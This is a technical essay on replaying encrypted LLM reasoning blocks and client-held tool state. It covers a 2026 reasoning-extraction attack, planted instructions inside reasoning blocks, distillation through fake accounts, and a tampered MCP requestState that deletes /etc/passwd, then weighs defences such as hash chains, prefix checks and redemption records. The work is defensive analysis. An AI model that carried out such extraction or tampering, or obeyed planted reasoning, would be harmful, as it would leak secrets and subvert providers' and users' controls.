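Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026. Before publishing, they reported their findings to the three providers and to Microsoft and Hugging Face. All three providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks. By August, the methods in the paper no longer reproduced the Codeforces results. On 11 August, Green added a link to the paper at the top of his post, describing it as a real working attack.

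A few days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a hands-on account that built on the paper. Security Arsenal's *Encrypted LLM Reasoning Traces Can Be Recovered* (17 August 2026) reports on it and treats the recovery of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning as a threat that companies still need to defend against.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the researchers, who had said only that their own attacks had stopped working. A fix may stop one way of getting a model to transcribe a block but miss other ways, and an account published in mid-August may describe tests run before the fix. Rehberger's work is therefore weak evidence that the providers had left a gap, but it is a good reason not to infer from the failure of the same attacks that nobody can extract reasoning.

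It is also uncertain what the fix was. Panfilov and colleagues say the providers mostly tightened their validation of blocks, for example by including session details so that a block verifies only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. This doesn't match what Anthropic has published about the models in the July tests. Anthropic's documentation from December 2026 says that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families can still read each other's blocks. None of the Claude models in the July table is on its list of models that check a block against the preceding conversation.

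Anthropic added that check later, for newer models. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. Anthropic says it added the check because customers could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block, and distillers were doing this with thousands of fake accounts. In May, the company had seen no security implications in replays.

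Something else must have stopped the July attacks on the older Claude models. Anthropic mentions classifiers that detect distillation and limits on moving reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones. A classifier would fit the evidence because it can reject a request to transcribe a block while still letting honest customers move blocks between the same two models. However, a reworded request would be more likely to get past a classifier than past a check of data covered by the tag. For OpenAI and Google, the evidence of a fix is the researchers' finding that the attacks no longer worked.

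These changes don't help developers whose reasoning blocks someone transcribed before August. Panfilov and colleagues advise treating any secret that a model reasoned about in a shared log as stolen, which means replacing any such passwords or API keys.

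## Can a reasoning block be tied to one place in one conversation?

Honest clients routinely replay reasoning blocks, for at least six reasons, so a provider can't reject a block just because it has seen it before.

| What the user wants | What the client sends |
|---|---|
| To continue a conversation | All the earlier blocks, with every request |
| To retry after a lost reply | The same request twice |
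| To correct an earlier message | Old blocks after text that has changed |
| To try two approaches from one point (a fork) | The same early blocks with two different endings |
| To shorten a long conversation (*compaction*) | Later blocks without some of the turns before them |
| To switch models | One model's blocks in a request to another model |

An attacker's request can look just like a legitimate one. An attacker who moves a block into an invented conversation sends an old block after changed text, and so does a user who corrects a typo. The attacks of 2026 worked because providers allowed nearly all such requests. Panfilov and colleagues propose a stricter design in an appendix to their paper, and Anthropic has since introduced a different one.

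### An account number under the tag

The simplest part of the proposal is to put the account's identifier in each block's associated data, so that the block fails verification in any other account. The server can check this without storing anything, but it doesn't stop distillers who replay blocks from their own account.

The identifier stands for whoever holds the account with the provider. If a shop serves all its customers through one account, they share one identifier, so this check wouldn't stop one customer from using another's block in the shop's chat. The shop has to keep their transcripts separate itself.

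### A chain through the conversation

To tie a block to its position, Panfilov and colleagues add a chain of hashes:

τ_(n+1) = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(τ_n ‖ salt_2) ‖ salt_1)

H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces. The salts are extra values that make it harder to guess the input from the hash. The server puts the result into the associated data of the next block, so the block verifies only if it follows the right predecessor.

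The formula needs a small repair. Panfilov and colleagues define τ_n as the reasoning in block n, but the formula makes τ_(n+1) a hash. If every τ is a hash, the reasoning never enters the chain, and each value depends only on the account, the session and the position. A version that does what they describe needs two symbols, r_n for the reasoning in block n and c_n for the chain value in its associated data:

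c_(n+1) = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(c_n ‖ r_n ‖ salt_2) ‖ salt_1)

Suppose a developer with account 7 opens session 12 and asks a model to find a bug, then to fix it, then to write a test. The model produces one reasoning block per turn. The first block has no predecessor, so its chain value c_1 comes from the account and session alone. The other two are:

c_2 = H(7 ‖ 12 ‖ H(c_1 ‖ r_1 ‖ salt_2) ‖ salt_1)

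c_3 = H(7 ‖ 12 ‖ H(c_2 ‖ r_2 ‖ salt_2) ‖ salt_1)

When the developer sends a fourth message along with the three blocks, the server works through them in order:

1. It computes c_1, checks block 1 with c_1 as associated data, and decrypts r_1.
2. It computes c_2 from c_1 and r_1, then checks and decrypts block 2.
3. It computes c_3 in the same way and checks block 3.
4. It computes c_4 and puts it into the associated data of the block it is about to issue.

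The server doesn't need to keep a record of the conversation if it can recover the salts. The proposal doesn't specify how, but the server could derive them from its secret key. Without records, the server has to read the session number from what the client returns, so it can check that all the blocks belong to the same session, but not that the session is the current one.

| What comes back | Result |
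|---|---|
| Blocks 1, 2, 3 from account 7 | Accepted |
| Blocks 1, 2, 3 from account 8 | Refused at block 1 |
| Block 3 alone in a new conversation | Refused, because block 2 is missing |
| Blocks 1, 3, 2 | Refused at block 3 |
| Blocks 1 and 3 | Refused at block 3 |
| Blocks 1 and 2, after the model has produced block 3 | Accepted |
| Block 1 alone | Accepted |
| Blocks 1, 2, 3 again a month later | Accepted |
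| Blocks 1, 2, 3, then "write out your earlier reasoning" | Accepted |

Replaying the whole conversation in order passes verification because the server computes the same values as the first time. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the chain to defeat large-scale extraction, because an attacker would need a full session instead of a single captured block.

That holds for a block from the middle of someone's long session. But if a distiller asks only one question per conversation, the full session is a single block, and the chain makes it no harder to replay. The chain also doesn't restrict which model can read the block. Panfilov and colleagues deliberately leave the model out of the chain so users can switch to a cheaper one, and they propose training models to refuse requests to transcribe reasoning.

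The formula also has no term for the visible messages, so a client could keep all three blocks and rewrite the questions around them. The paper elsewhere suggests hashing the exact prompt and the preceding conversation into the MAC, which would prevent this but would also break more edits made by honest clients.

### Four properties, one of which honest clients violate

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a chained design could have:

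- P1, *reasoning ordinality*: if block Y depends on block X, the server can verify that X came first.
- P2, *full reasoning integrity*: each block directly follows the one before it, with none left out.
- P3, *leak monitoring*: the provider continuously looks for word-for-word matches between published text and decoded reasoning that turns up in support requests or abuse reports, and flags the account involved.
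- P4, *non-replayability*: the server never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or any other.

P3 only reveals a leak after it has happened. P4 is the single-use guarantee.

In the example, the second request returns block 1 for the first time. The third request returns block 1 again, so a server that enforced P4 literally would refuse that request, and no conversation could get past its second turn. In a conversation of 20 requests with one block per answer, an honest client returns blocks 190 times in total (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19), of which 19 are first appearances and 171 are replays.

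A narrower rule might work better. The server could accept a block any number of times as history but let only one new answer follow it. It would then catch a client that returns blocks 1 and 2 after the model has produced block 3. But it would also refuse a retry after a lost reply and reject forks, despite the promise in the same appendix to support them. If the provider let users declare forks, a client could declare one to get rid of the latest reasoning. The server would also have to remember the latest block of every session.

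Providers have good reason to give up this guarantee for reasoning. Many chat products have a button for regenerating an answer, which rolls the conversation back one turn and usually harms nobody. If the conversation includes something that must happen only once, such as a refund, the service that issues it has to keep the record of it.

A less strict form of P4 is more practical. Panfilov and colleagues suggest flagging accounts that rapidly submit the same block in many unrelated sessions, and revoking individual blocks after suspicious replays. Both measures tolerate occasional reuse, but the provider has to keep a record of which blocks it has seen or revoked.

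### Compaction and forks

P2 conflicts with compaction. Suppose a conversation has eight blocks and the client drops the first four to save space. To check block 5, the server needs c_4 and r_4, which are gone. It could recompute the chain without the missing blocks, but then it would have to reissue every block that follows.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend a Merkle tree with the blocks as leaves. After compaction, the provider keeps only the root, or the roots of a few subtrees. With the hash for blocks 1 to 4, it can still check that blocks 5 to 8 are genuine, complete and in order. If the client keeps blocks 1, 2, 7 and 8, the provider can verify that each pair is unbroken and that the first pair came before the second. This provides P1 for every surviving block and P2 for any unbroken stretch of them.

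A root takes 32 bytes, so the roots of a billion conversations would fit in 32 GB. The bigger drawback is that the service would no longer be stateless, since whichever server answers the next request must be able to find the root. If the provider instead authenticated the root with a tag and gave it to the client to store, the client could return an older root with the older blocks that match it.

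A fork inherits the chain up to the split, and each branch then continues separately. A block from one branch fails in the other because its predecessors differ.

### Blocks that already exist

A new format doesn't protect blocks that are already public. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retiring every key the provider used before the format changed and refusing any block that names a retired key. Published blocks would then be useless to anyone who hasn't already transcribed them. Honest customers would also lose the use of their saved blocks, including a company that has paused an agent and means to resume it.

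For these customers, they suggest that the server accept both formats for a limited period, and that a service reissue archived blocks in the new format once the provider has confirmed that the account owned the original session. Confirming ownership is difficult because the old blocks name neither a user nor a session. The provider would need other records, and it may have none for customers who have forbidden it to keep data. Strangers can also keep using published blocks until the period ends.

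### What Anthropic checks now

Anthropic's *prefix check* is stricter than the proposed chain. According to Anthropic, a thinking block on the affected models depends on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools, and every earlier message. If any of these changes, all the blocks after the change fail the check. The developer can choose whether the server returns an error or drops the failed blocks and lets the model answer.

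Resending, retrying and forking still work under this rule because they leave everything before the surviving blocks unchanged. Correcting an early message invalidates the reasoning that followed it. This is arguably right, since the model reasoned about text that is no longer there, but it happens even when the correction changes only a comma.

The check also makes it harder to plant an instruction in a shared conversation. The attacker can no longer produce the block in another conversation and paste it in. They have to get the model to reason about the instruction in the conversation they publish, and they must leave the text that prompted this reasoning where the victim can read it.

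Compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary, was the most disruptive case because it changes the text before every later block. Many programs do this themselves, but Anthropic now offers to do it on its own servers, where it can summarise older turns and keep recent ones word for word. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar arrangement, in which the client keeps sending the full history and the server edits it before it reaches the model. These edits never invalidate thinking blocks. A separate feature lets developers add or remove tools during a conversation without changing earlier turns.

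According to Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on the company's own API, but no model outside the pair can read theirs. Opus 5.5 can read Sonnet 5.5's blocks, and Sonnet 5.5 can read Haiku 5.5's, but not the reverse. When a conversation switches between these models, its reasoning can therefore move to a stronger model but not to a weaker one, which closes the route that made extraction easy.

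Honest customers lose the earlier reasoning when they switch to a cheaper model partway through a task. The server drops the blocks that the new model can't read, without returning an error or charging for them. The original model can read its blocks again if the customer switches back and the client has kept them.

Account binding covers blocks from fewer models. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's own API, the "account" is the customer's whole organization. On several newer models, the server can also leave out blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing, which amounts to revocation by account.

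A customer can still return a whole conversation unchanged and ask the model to write out its reasoning, so Anthropic also relies on the model and its filters. Anthropic warns that several of its models might refuse such a request, with the refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

Servers rejected genuine blocks during an outage in January 2026, before the prefix check existed. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reported that signatures from one cloud platform were failing on another and advised customers not to mix traffic between platforms. Fixing the servers did not repair the faulty blocks already in customers' transcripts, so blocks received during an eight-hour window could still cause errors on a different platform.

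### OpenAI's compaction items

OpenAI also shortens conversations on its servers, but it gives the result to the client in encrypted form. According to OpenAI, when a conversation passes a set length, the server produces a *compaction item* that carries the important state and reasoning in fewer tokens, and the client may then delete everything before it. Customers who forbid storage can use this too. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's description of a separate compaction service. That service keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning with one encrypted item.

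If the client has deleted the earlier turns, the server can't check the item against them. The item becomes the first link of a new chain, so, like block 1 in the example, it has no predecessor that could reveal a replay. The provider could still bind it to an account, a session and any messages the client keeps. OpenAI's compaction guide doesn't specify which of these the item is bound to, but it refers developers who change a conversation's history to advice headed "Keep the prefix unchanged", which suggests a rule similar to Anthropic's.

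Returning an old compaction item can also restore tools along with the old reasoning. Automatic compaction stores the definitions of tools that the developer added during the conversation, and the model can call those tools again when the item is returned. But for tools on remote MCP servers, the item stores only a label, and the client must supply the current address and credentials with the next request. An old item therefore can't restore a password that the developer has since changed.

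### Keeping the reasoning somewhere else

Providers could avoid many of these difficulties by not giving encrypted reasoning to clients at all. There are three other designs.

| Design | What the provider stores | Privacy | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client holds encrypted reasoning | A key | The provider need not keep the content, but customers can't read or redact what they hold | Any server can answer; binding limits editing |
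| Provider holds reasoning under an identifier | All the reasoning | Published logs contain only identifiers, but the provider keeps the content | The provider can enforce the latest version; the conversation depends on its records |
| Provider discards reasoning after each turn | Nothing | No old reasoning to leak | The model may have to repeat work |
| Client holds plaintext reasoning with a tag | A key | Customers can inspect it, and so can anyone who gets the log | Competitors can train on it directly |

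Holding the reasoning on the server does not by itself rule out replay or extraction, though Panfilov and colleagues say it does. A client can copy an identifier as easily as a reasoning block, so the server must check which account is using it. A user can also still ask the model to repeat what it was thinking. The advantage of holding the reasoning on the server is that the provider has a record of the conversation, which it can use to tell an old version from the latest one.

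Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. A long block of 12,000 tokens takes about 48 kB at four characters per token, so a billion such blocks would need about 48 TB before backups. But customers who forbid the provider to keep data can't use this design. Client-held reasoning doesn't guarantee them privacy either. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 require 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception, even though customers carry the reasoning.

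Server-held state also ties customers to the provider's rules. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complained that OpenAI wouldn't supply the encrypted reasoning for responses it had stored. The developer therefore couldn't move a conversation to another project or resume it after 30 days.

Discarding reasoning prevents replay only if it happens before the block can be reused. Older Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, ignore reasoning from completed turns but keep the blocks of the turn in progress, which they need when a tool result arrives. This didn't protect them in July 2026, because Panfilov and colleagues put the stolen block into the current turn. To prevent this, the provider would have to neither store nor return any reasoning, and the model would lose its reasoning at every tool call. Even dropping blocks only between turns can raise costs,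 since Anthropic warns that dropping them can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay most for.

If providers returned reasoning as plaintext with a tag, users could see a planted instruction or a leaked password. They couldn't remove just the password, because any change to the block would invalidate the tag, but they would know which block to delete. Replay would still work unless the tag also covered the context. The provider would lose its protection against distillation, and users would see any harmful details in the reasoning that the model left out of its answer. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider disabling encryption for older models, where these drawbacks are smaller, so that more people can monitor how models reason.

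### Can the model tell that the reasoning isn't its own?

If models could recognise a reasoning block that doesn't belong in a conversation, providers could allow every honest edit and rely on the model to ignore misplaced blocks. The evidence from 2026 is limited and not encouraging. In one planted-instruction demonstration by Panfilov and colleagues, a block from Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, misled Opus 4.7. The researchers reported two successes and didn't count failures, so the results don't give a detection rate.

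They also measured how inserted reasoning affects models with published weights, where a user can write the beginning of the reasoning. For each of 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, they gave each model the first 1% of Opus 4.8's transcribed reasoning and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. They then measured how many words and short phrases the answer shared with the opening of Opus's own answer, taking the closest match from batches of up to 100 attempts.

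| Model | Problems | Overlap without inserted reasoning | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi-K3 | Other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Kimi-K3's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems, while Inkling's hardly changed. An opening taken from Inkling had no significant effect on Kimi-K3. The researchers wanted to know whether Kimi-K3's developers had trained it on Claude's reasoning, but the experiment can't establish that. The researchers didn't ask either model whether it had written the opening, so Inkling may have ignored it without recognising it as foreign. A few words from another company's model were enough to change Kimi-K3's answers, so a model like it would be a poor guard against foreign text.

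Better recognition would help with only some replays. A model that always recognized its own writing could identify a block's author, which the tag already shows. When a block is replayed to the model that wrote it, the reasoning is the model's own, but from another time or conversation. The model would have to detect that the block doesn't fit its surroundings, and many blocks in legitimate conversations don't fit either, because users edit messages, drop old turns and switch models.

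A model's judgement also varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model caught 95% of misplaced blocks, independently each time. A client that can resend its request freely would need 20 attempts on average to get one through. An attacker who plants a block in a published run may get only one attempt per victim, but would still succeed with one victim in 20.

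## How should a tool server protect state that the client carries?

Some tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) now give their unfinished work to the client, an AI application, to hold. Typical work for these servers includes refunds, deletions and bookings. An honest client returns a reasoning block with every request, but a refund should go through only once.

A tool often has to ask the user something before it can finish. Until July 2026, the server kept the call open and sent its question back over the same connection. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026) describes how this fails behind a load balancer. Server A asks the question and waits, but the answer arrives at server B. As with sessions, the operator needs a shared store or fixed routing. Server A also has to stay in memory until the user answers, which could take months or never happen.

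The revision of 28 July 2026, which also removed sessions, adopted Roth and McCaffrey's alternative. The server ends the call early and gives the client the state needed to continue, which the client returns in a new call.

### One call in two halves

Suppose customer 7 asks an AI assistant to get $40 back for order 55.

1. The client calls the shop's refund tool with the order number and the amount.
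2. The server establishes that the order qualifies, but it needs to know whether the customer wants the money on a card or as store credit. It returns a result of type `input_required`, with the question in a field called `inputRequests` and its own notes in a field called `requestState`.
3. The client asks the customer.
4. The client repeats the original call with the same arguments, the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
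5. Whichever server receives this second call reads the notes, pays the refund and returns an ordinary result.

The client must not inspect or change the notes. It must also give the second call a new request number, because the protocol treats the two calls as independent.

A server can also return state without asking a question. Roth and McCaffrey suggest this for an overloaded server, which can give the client a half-finished calculation for another server to continue.

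### What a client can do with unprotected notes

When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate of the new revision, its sample server asked for permission to delete three files. The sample `requestState` looks scrambled, but it is only base64, a public way of writing data as letters and digits. Anyone can decode it to:

{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}

It has no tag, so a client could edit the text, re-encode it and return it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) works through such an attack on a nearly identical state. The client changes step 1 to step 2 and replaces the three files with `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Linux machine. The server resumes after the confirmation step, although nobody has confirmed anything, and deletes the file the attacker chose. A server would be safe only if it checked every field again,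 including the customer's right to delete that file.

The final specification's example fills this field with "AEAD-protected blob" (AEAD is authenticated encryption with associated data). A developer who copied the earlier sample would have copied an unprotected design.

### What the specification requires

The specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that a developer may depart from with good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* gives servers these rules:

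| Rule for the server | Strength |
|---|---|
| Treat returned state as input that an attacker controls | MUST |
| Protect the state's integrity if it influences authorization, access to resources or business logic, and reject state that fails the check | MUST |
| Leave out this protection if tampering can cause nothing worse than a failed request | MAY |
| Put the logged-in user under the protection and reject state from anyone else | SHOULD |
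| Include a short expiry and reject state that arrives later | SHOULD |
| Include an identifier for the original request, such as the method and a hash of its important parameters, and reject state that comes with a different request | SHOULD |
| Enforce single use on the server if the state must work at most once | MUST |

The specification warns that user, expiry and request binding "do not by themselves guarantee single-use". They limit who can replay the state, for how long and for which request. The last rule leaves the developer to decide how to enforce single use.

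The exception for harmless tampering is narrow. In one of Roth and McCaffrey's examples, a tool that closes bug reports asks how the developer resolved the bug, then carries the answer, "Duplicate", in base64 while it asks a second question. A client gains little by changing "Duplicate" to "Fixed", since it could have answered "Fixed" to begin with. But it could insert a value that was not an allowed answer, and a server that checks answers only when they first arrive would accept it. Such state influences business logic, so it needs a tag.

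Roth and McCaffrey's proposal only recommended protection against tampering, but it required servers to bind any user-specific state to its user. The final text instead requires tamper protection and recommends user binding. Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*, part of the beta documentation for the TypeScript library, still lists user binding as a MUST.

### Inside the Python envelope

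Most developers don't write these checks themselves. The official Python library wraps the server's state in an encrypted envelope, using the code in Model Context Protocol's *request_state*. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK* (2026) lists the current release as version 2.3.0, from 2 October 2026. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the envelope since version 2.0.0.

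| Field | Contents | Check when the state comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `v` | Version of the envelope format | Must be the version the server uses |
| `iat` | Time of issue | Must not lie in the future, apart from a small allowance for clock differences |
| `exp` | Time of expiry, by default 600 seconds after issue | Must still be ahead |
| `m` | Method, such as a tool call | Must match the current request |
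| `t` | Target: the name of the tool or prompt, or the address of the resource | Must match the current request |
| `a` | Hash of the arguments | Must match a hash of the current arguments |
| `aud` | Audience: by default, the server's name | Must match this server |
| `p` | Principal: the user, identified from the access token | Must match the user making the current request |
| `s` | The server's own notes | None; the library passes them to the tool |

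The library encrypts the whole envelope with AES-256-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption. The associated data contains only the format version and a short fingerprint that identifies the key. The user and the request are inside the encrypted message, where the authentication tag protects them as well as it would in the associated data. The server compares them with the current request after decrypting the message, so it can log exactly which check failed. Whichever check fails, the client gets the same reply, "Invalid or expired requestState".

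None of these checks looks for earlier use, and the server keeps no list of the encryption nonces it has seen.

The other protections depend on how the developer sets up the server. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the library's guide, lists several conditions:

- By default, each process generates its own key when it starts. A second server, or the same server after a restart, rejects the state, and the customer has to start again. Servers behind a load balancer need a shared key.
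- The user check does nothing if the server has no login, or if a proxy in front of it handles the login, unless the developer supplies the user's identity some other way.
- If the access token names the client program but not the person, everyone who uses that program may count as the same user.
- The library's low-level server class sends the notes exactly as the developer wrote them until the developer adds the protection.

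The library gives each new round a fresh 600 seconds, so the expiry doesn't limit the age of notes that the tool copies from one round to the next. A cookie has the same gap if the shop renews its timestamp on every visit. The specification recommends that a server ask again when an answer is missing. If the tool copies its notes each time, customer 7's client could keep the finding that order 55 qualifies in use all afternoon by returning the state without an answer. The tool can prevent this by recording the time of the finding in its notes and checking it.

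According to its beta documentation, the TypeScript library doesn't protect the state by default. An optional helper adds a MAC and a 600-second expiry but doesn't encrypt the state, so the client can read it. Developers must set another option to bind the state to a user or a method.

### One refund, paid twice

In this example, the shop has set up everything in the Python library correctly. At 12:00 the server finds that order 55 qualifies and issues an envelope that expires at 12:10. Customer 7's client returns the envelope at 12:01 with the answer "card", then sends both again at 12:05.

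| Check | At 12:01 | At 12:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Valid | Valid |
| Expiry | Nine minutes left | Five minutes left |
| Method, tool and arguments | Match | Match |
| Server name | Matches | Matches |
| User | Customer 7 | Customer 7 |
| What the server does | Pays $40 | Pays another $40 |

This can happen even when the customer is honest. If the connection breaks at 12:01, after the payment but before the reply, the client doesn't know whether the refund went through. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses a response this way must send the request again under a new number. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work. But the server can't take back money it has already sent.

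Payment systems usually handle such retries with an *idempotency key*, an identifier the caller attaches to every attempt at an operation so that the receiver performs it only once. MCP has no field for this key. When MarlzRana offered to add one to the Python library in March 2026, a maintainer replied that the protocol would have to define the field first, and that its designers had put this off to a later proposal. The July revision's list of changes doesn't include the field. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, which warned that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

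A tool can still ask for a key as an ordinary argument. Slides by Munjal show a refund tool that does this and returns the stored result when a key is repeated. Letting the caller choose the key works for honest retries, but a dishonest client would choose a new one each time. The shop should choose the identifier itself and put it in the protected notes.

### Adding a redemption record

The shop gives the refund for order 55 a redemption number, R1, writes it into the notes, and keeps a table of redemption numbers in its database. At 12:01 the server finds no entry for R1, so it pays and stores the number with the result. At 12:05 it finds the entry and returns the stored result, "$40 refunded to card", without paying again. An honest client that missed the receipt can therefore still get it, while replaying the notes doesn't get a dishonest client a second refund. Körbächer points out that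 only operations that must not run twice need the extra storage.

R1 must identify the refund rather than the envelope, just as the ten cookies for one credit needed a shared identifier. Otherwise, customer 7 could get an extra payment with each new call.

The shop also has to decide when two refunds count as the same one, because a customer may be entitled to two partial refunds on one order. Limiting total refunds to the price of the order would not stop every duplicate. If order 55 had cost $100, a second $40 refund would bring the total to only $80 and be allowed.

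The table has to keep R1 until every envelope that carries it has expired. In a tool that asks two questions, a client could replay its first answer just before the first envelope expires and receive a second envelope that is valid for another ten minutes. If the server deleted R1 ten minutes after the payment, it would accept that second envelope. A shop that permanently stores R1 with the order avoids the problem.

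### Two servers and a crash

Say the shop runs servers A and B with a shared key. They also need a shared table, and looking up R1 and recording it must be one indivisible step. tianpan.co's *Exactly Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) advises inserting a row marked "pending" before doing anything else, rather than reading first and writing afterwards. If the redemption number is the table's primary key and both servers try to insert R1, the database accepts only one insertion. The server whose insertion fails doesn't start its own refund.

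That server can then return notes without a question, which signals the client to retry shortly. The Python client waits 50 milliseconds before the first such retry and at most 250 before each later one. With its default limit of ten rounds, it gives up after about two seconds.

A crash is harder to handle because the payment company and the shop's database are separate systems, and the server can't update both at once. The table compares what happens under three designs when the server crashes and the client tries again.

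| When the server crashes | Pay, then record | Record as paid, then pay | Record as pending, pay with R1 as the key, then record as paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | Retry pays | Retry pays | Retry pays |
| Between recording and paying, in either order | Retry pays a second time | Customer never gets the money | Retry repeats the payment request with R1; the company pays only if it hasn't yet |
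| After the last step, before the reply | Retry gets the stored result | Retry gets the stored result | Retry gets the stored result |

The third design requires a payment company that accepts idempotency keys. The shop sends R1 as the key, so the company recognises a repeated request. A server that finds R1 marked "pending" can therefore safely send the payment request again, even if it can't tell whether the other server has crashed or is just slow. Without such a key, the server would have to check with the company whether the payment had gone through, and if the company offered no way to check, a member of staff would have to find out.

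If customer 7 chooses store credit, the shop doesn't need the payment company and can write the credit and the redemption record to its own database in a single transaction. A crash then leaves both records or neither. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (tianpan.co, 2026) makes the same distinction for software that automatically resumes interrupted work. The software can ensure that its own steps run once, but a call to another company may happen more than once unless it includes an idempotency key. Agents that resume from an old checkpoint can repeat payments for the same reason.

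### The notes themselves or a pointer to them

The server could also keep its notes and give the client only a reference, such as Körbächer's example `pending:7f3a9c21`. The choice affects more than storage:

| | State by value | State by reference |
|---|---|---|
| What the client holds | The notes, under a tag | An identifier |
| What the server stores | A key, and a record of each refund it pays | The notes for every call that is waiting for an answer |
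| Which servers can continue the call | Any server with the key | Any server that can reach the stored notes |
| If staff withdraw the approval at 12:03 | The envelope stays valid until 12:10 unless the server checks a separate record | The server deletes or changes the notes, and the next call fails |
| Old versions | The client can return one | The client always gets the current one |
| If the database is down | The server can still ask further questions, but not pay safely | The call can't continue |

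For a refund, the server needs a database for the redemption record anyway, so using a reference adds less overhead than it first appears. Carrying the state by value mainly reduces what the server stores for calls that nobody finishes. If 1,000 customers start a refund and 100 complete it, the shop stores 100 redemption records, whereas with references it would store 1,000 sets of notes and have to clean up 900. Körbächer recommends passing state by value for small, short exchanges, and by reference when the state is large, sensitive or likely to change while the client is away.

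A reference doesn't prevent double payment by itself. The server still has to mark the notes as used atomically, and it can still crash between making the payment and recording it.

MCP recommends references for any state that must last beyond one call. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) describes a shop where one tool creates a basket and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the AI model then passes to the tools for adding items and paying. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers found that 90.0% did not use session identifiers in their own code, and only 2.5% stored application data under them. Few servers therefore needed redesigning when MCP removed sessions.

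These identifiers end up in chat logs and in instructions to other agents, so Alexander advises servers to check on every call that the identifier belongs to the logged-in user. In Madabhushi's version of the basket, the server looks up the basket and its owner together. It gives the same answer whether the basket doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else, so that a stranger can't learn which identifiers exist by trying them.

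### State that works for whoever holds it

A *bearer credential* works for anyone who has it. Körbächer notes that `requestState` becomes one if possessing it is enough to resume a privileged operation. The old session identifiers had this weakness too. According to Alexander, the Python library used to route requests by session identifier without checking that they came from the user who had opened the session, so any other logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session.

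Encrypting the state doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen envelope, because the thief can return it without reading it. Clients may copy `requestState` into logs, traces and stored conversations, and the Python guide suggests saving it to the developer's own storage when one process asks the user and another sends the answer. The thief also needs the original arguments to pass the request check, but a log that contains the envelope probably contains them too. A working user check prevents the envelope from being used in another account, but without one, anyone who reads the log within ten minutes can use it.

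A server without a login can check only the identifier or envelope. Alexander recommends that such a server generate identifiers with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and limit their lifetime.

The tag covers the state that the server wrote, but not the client's replies to questions such as "card or store credit?" or "delete 3 files?". A "yes" therefore shows that the client sent it, but not that a person agreed. The sample client in the Python guide, for example, accepts every question and fills in a fixed value without asking anyone. For an important decision, the server can send a web address where the customer logs in and confirms. The server stores the confirmation in its own database under an identifier that it also puts in `requestState`, and looks it up when the client repeats the call.

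## What goes wrong when an agent resumes from a genuine but old checkpoint?

An agent program can't refuse every old checkpoint the way a tool server can refuse a refund it has already paid, because checkpoints are saved so that someone can go back to them. For example, a developer whose agent has just deleted the wrong files wants to restore the project as it was ten minutes ago. That would be impossible if the program used a monotonic counter to accept only the newest checkpoint.

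Returning to an earlier checkpoint can also make agents more capable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let a stuck agent go back to an earlier checkpoint with a note about what it had already tried. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini completed more tasks this way than when they had to repair their mistakes in place or start over. The system restores the agent's conversation and project files together, but it can't undo actions outside those files, such as sending an email.

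### Three levels of checkpoint

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, sort checkpoints by how much they restore.

| Level | Examples | What the checkpoint saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (the software that runs the agent's model calls and tools) | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, intermediate results and remaining steps | Files and running programs |
| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
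| Whole machine | E2B | The files and memory of an isolated virtual computer, including running programs | Everything outside that computer |

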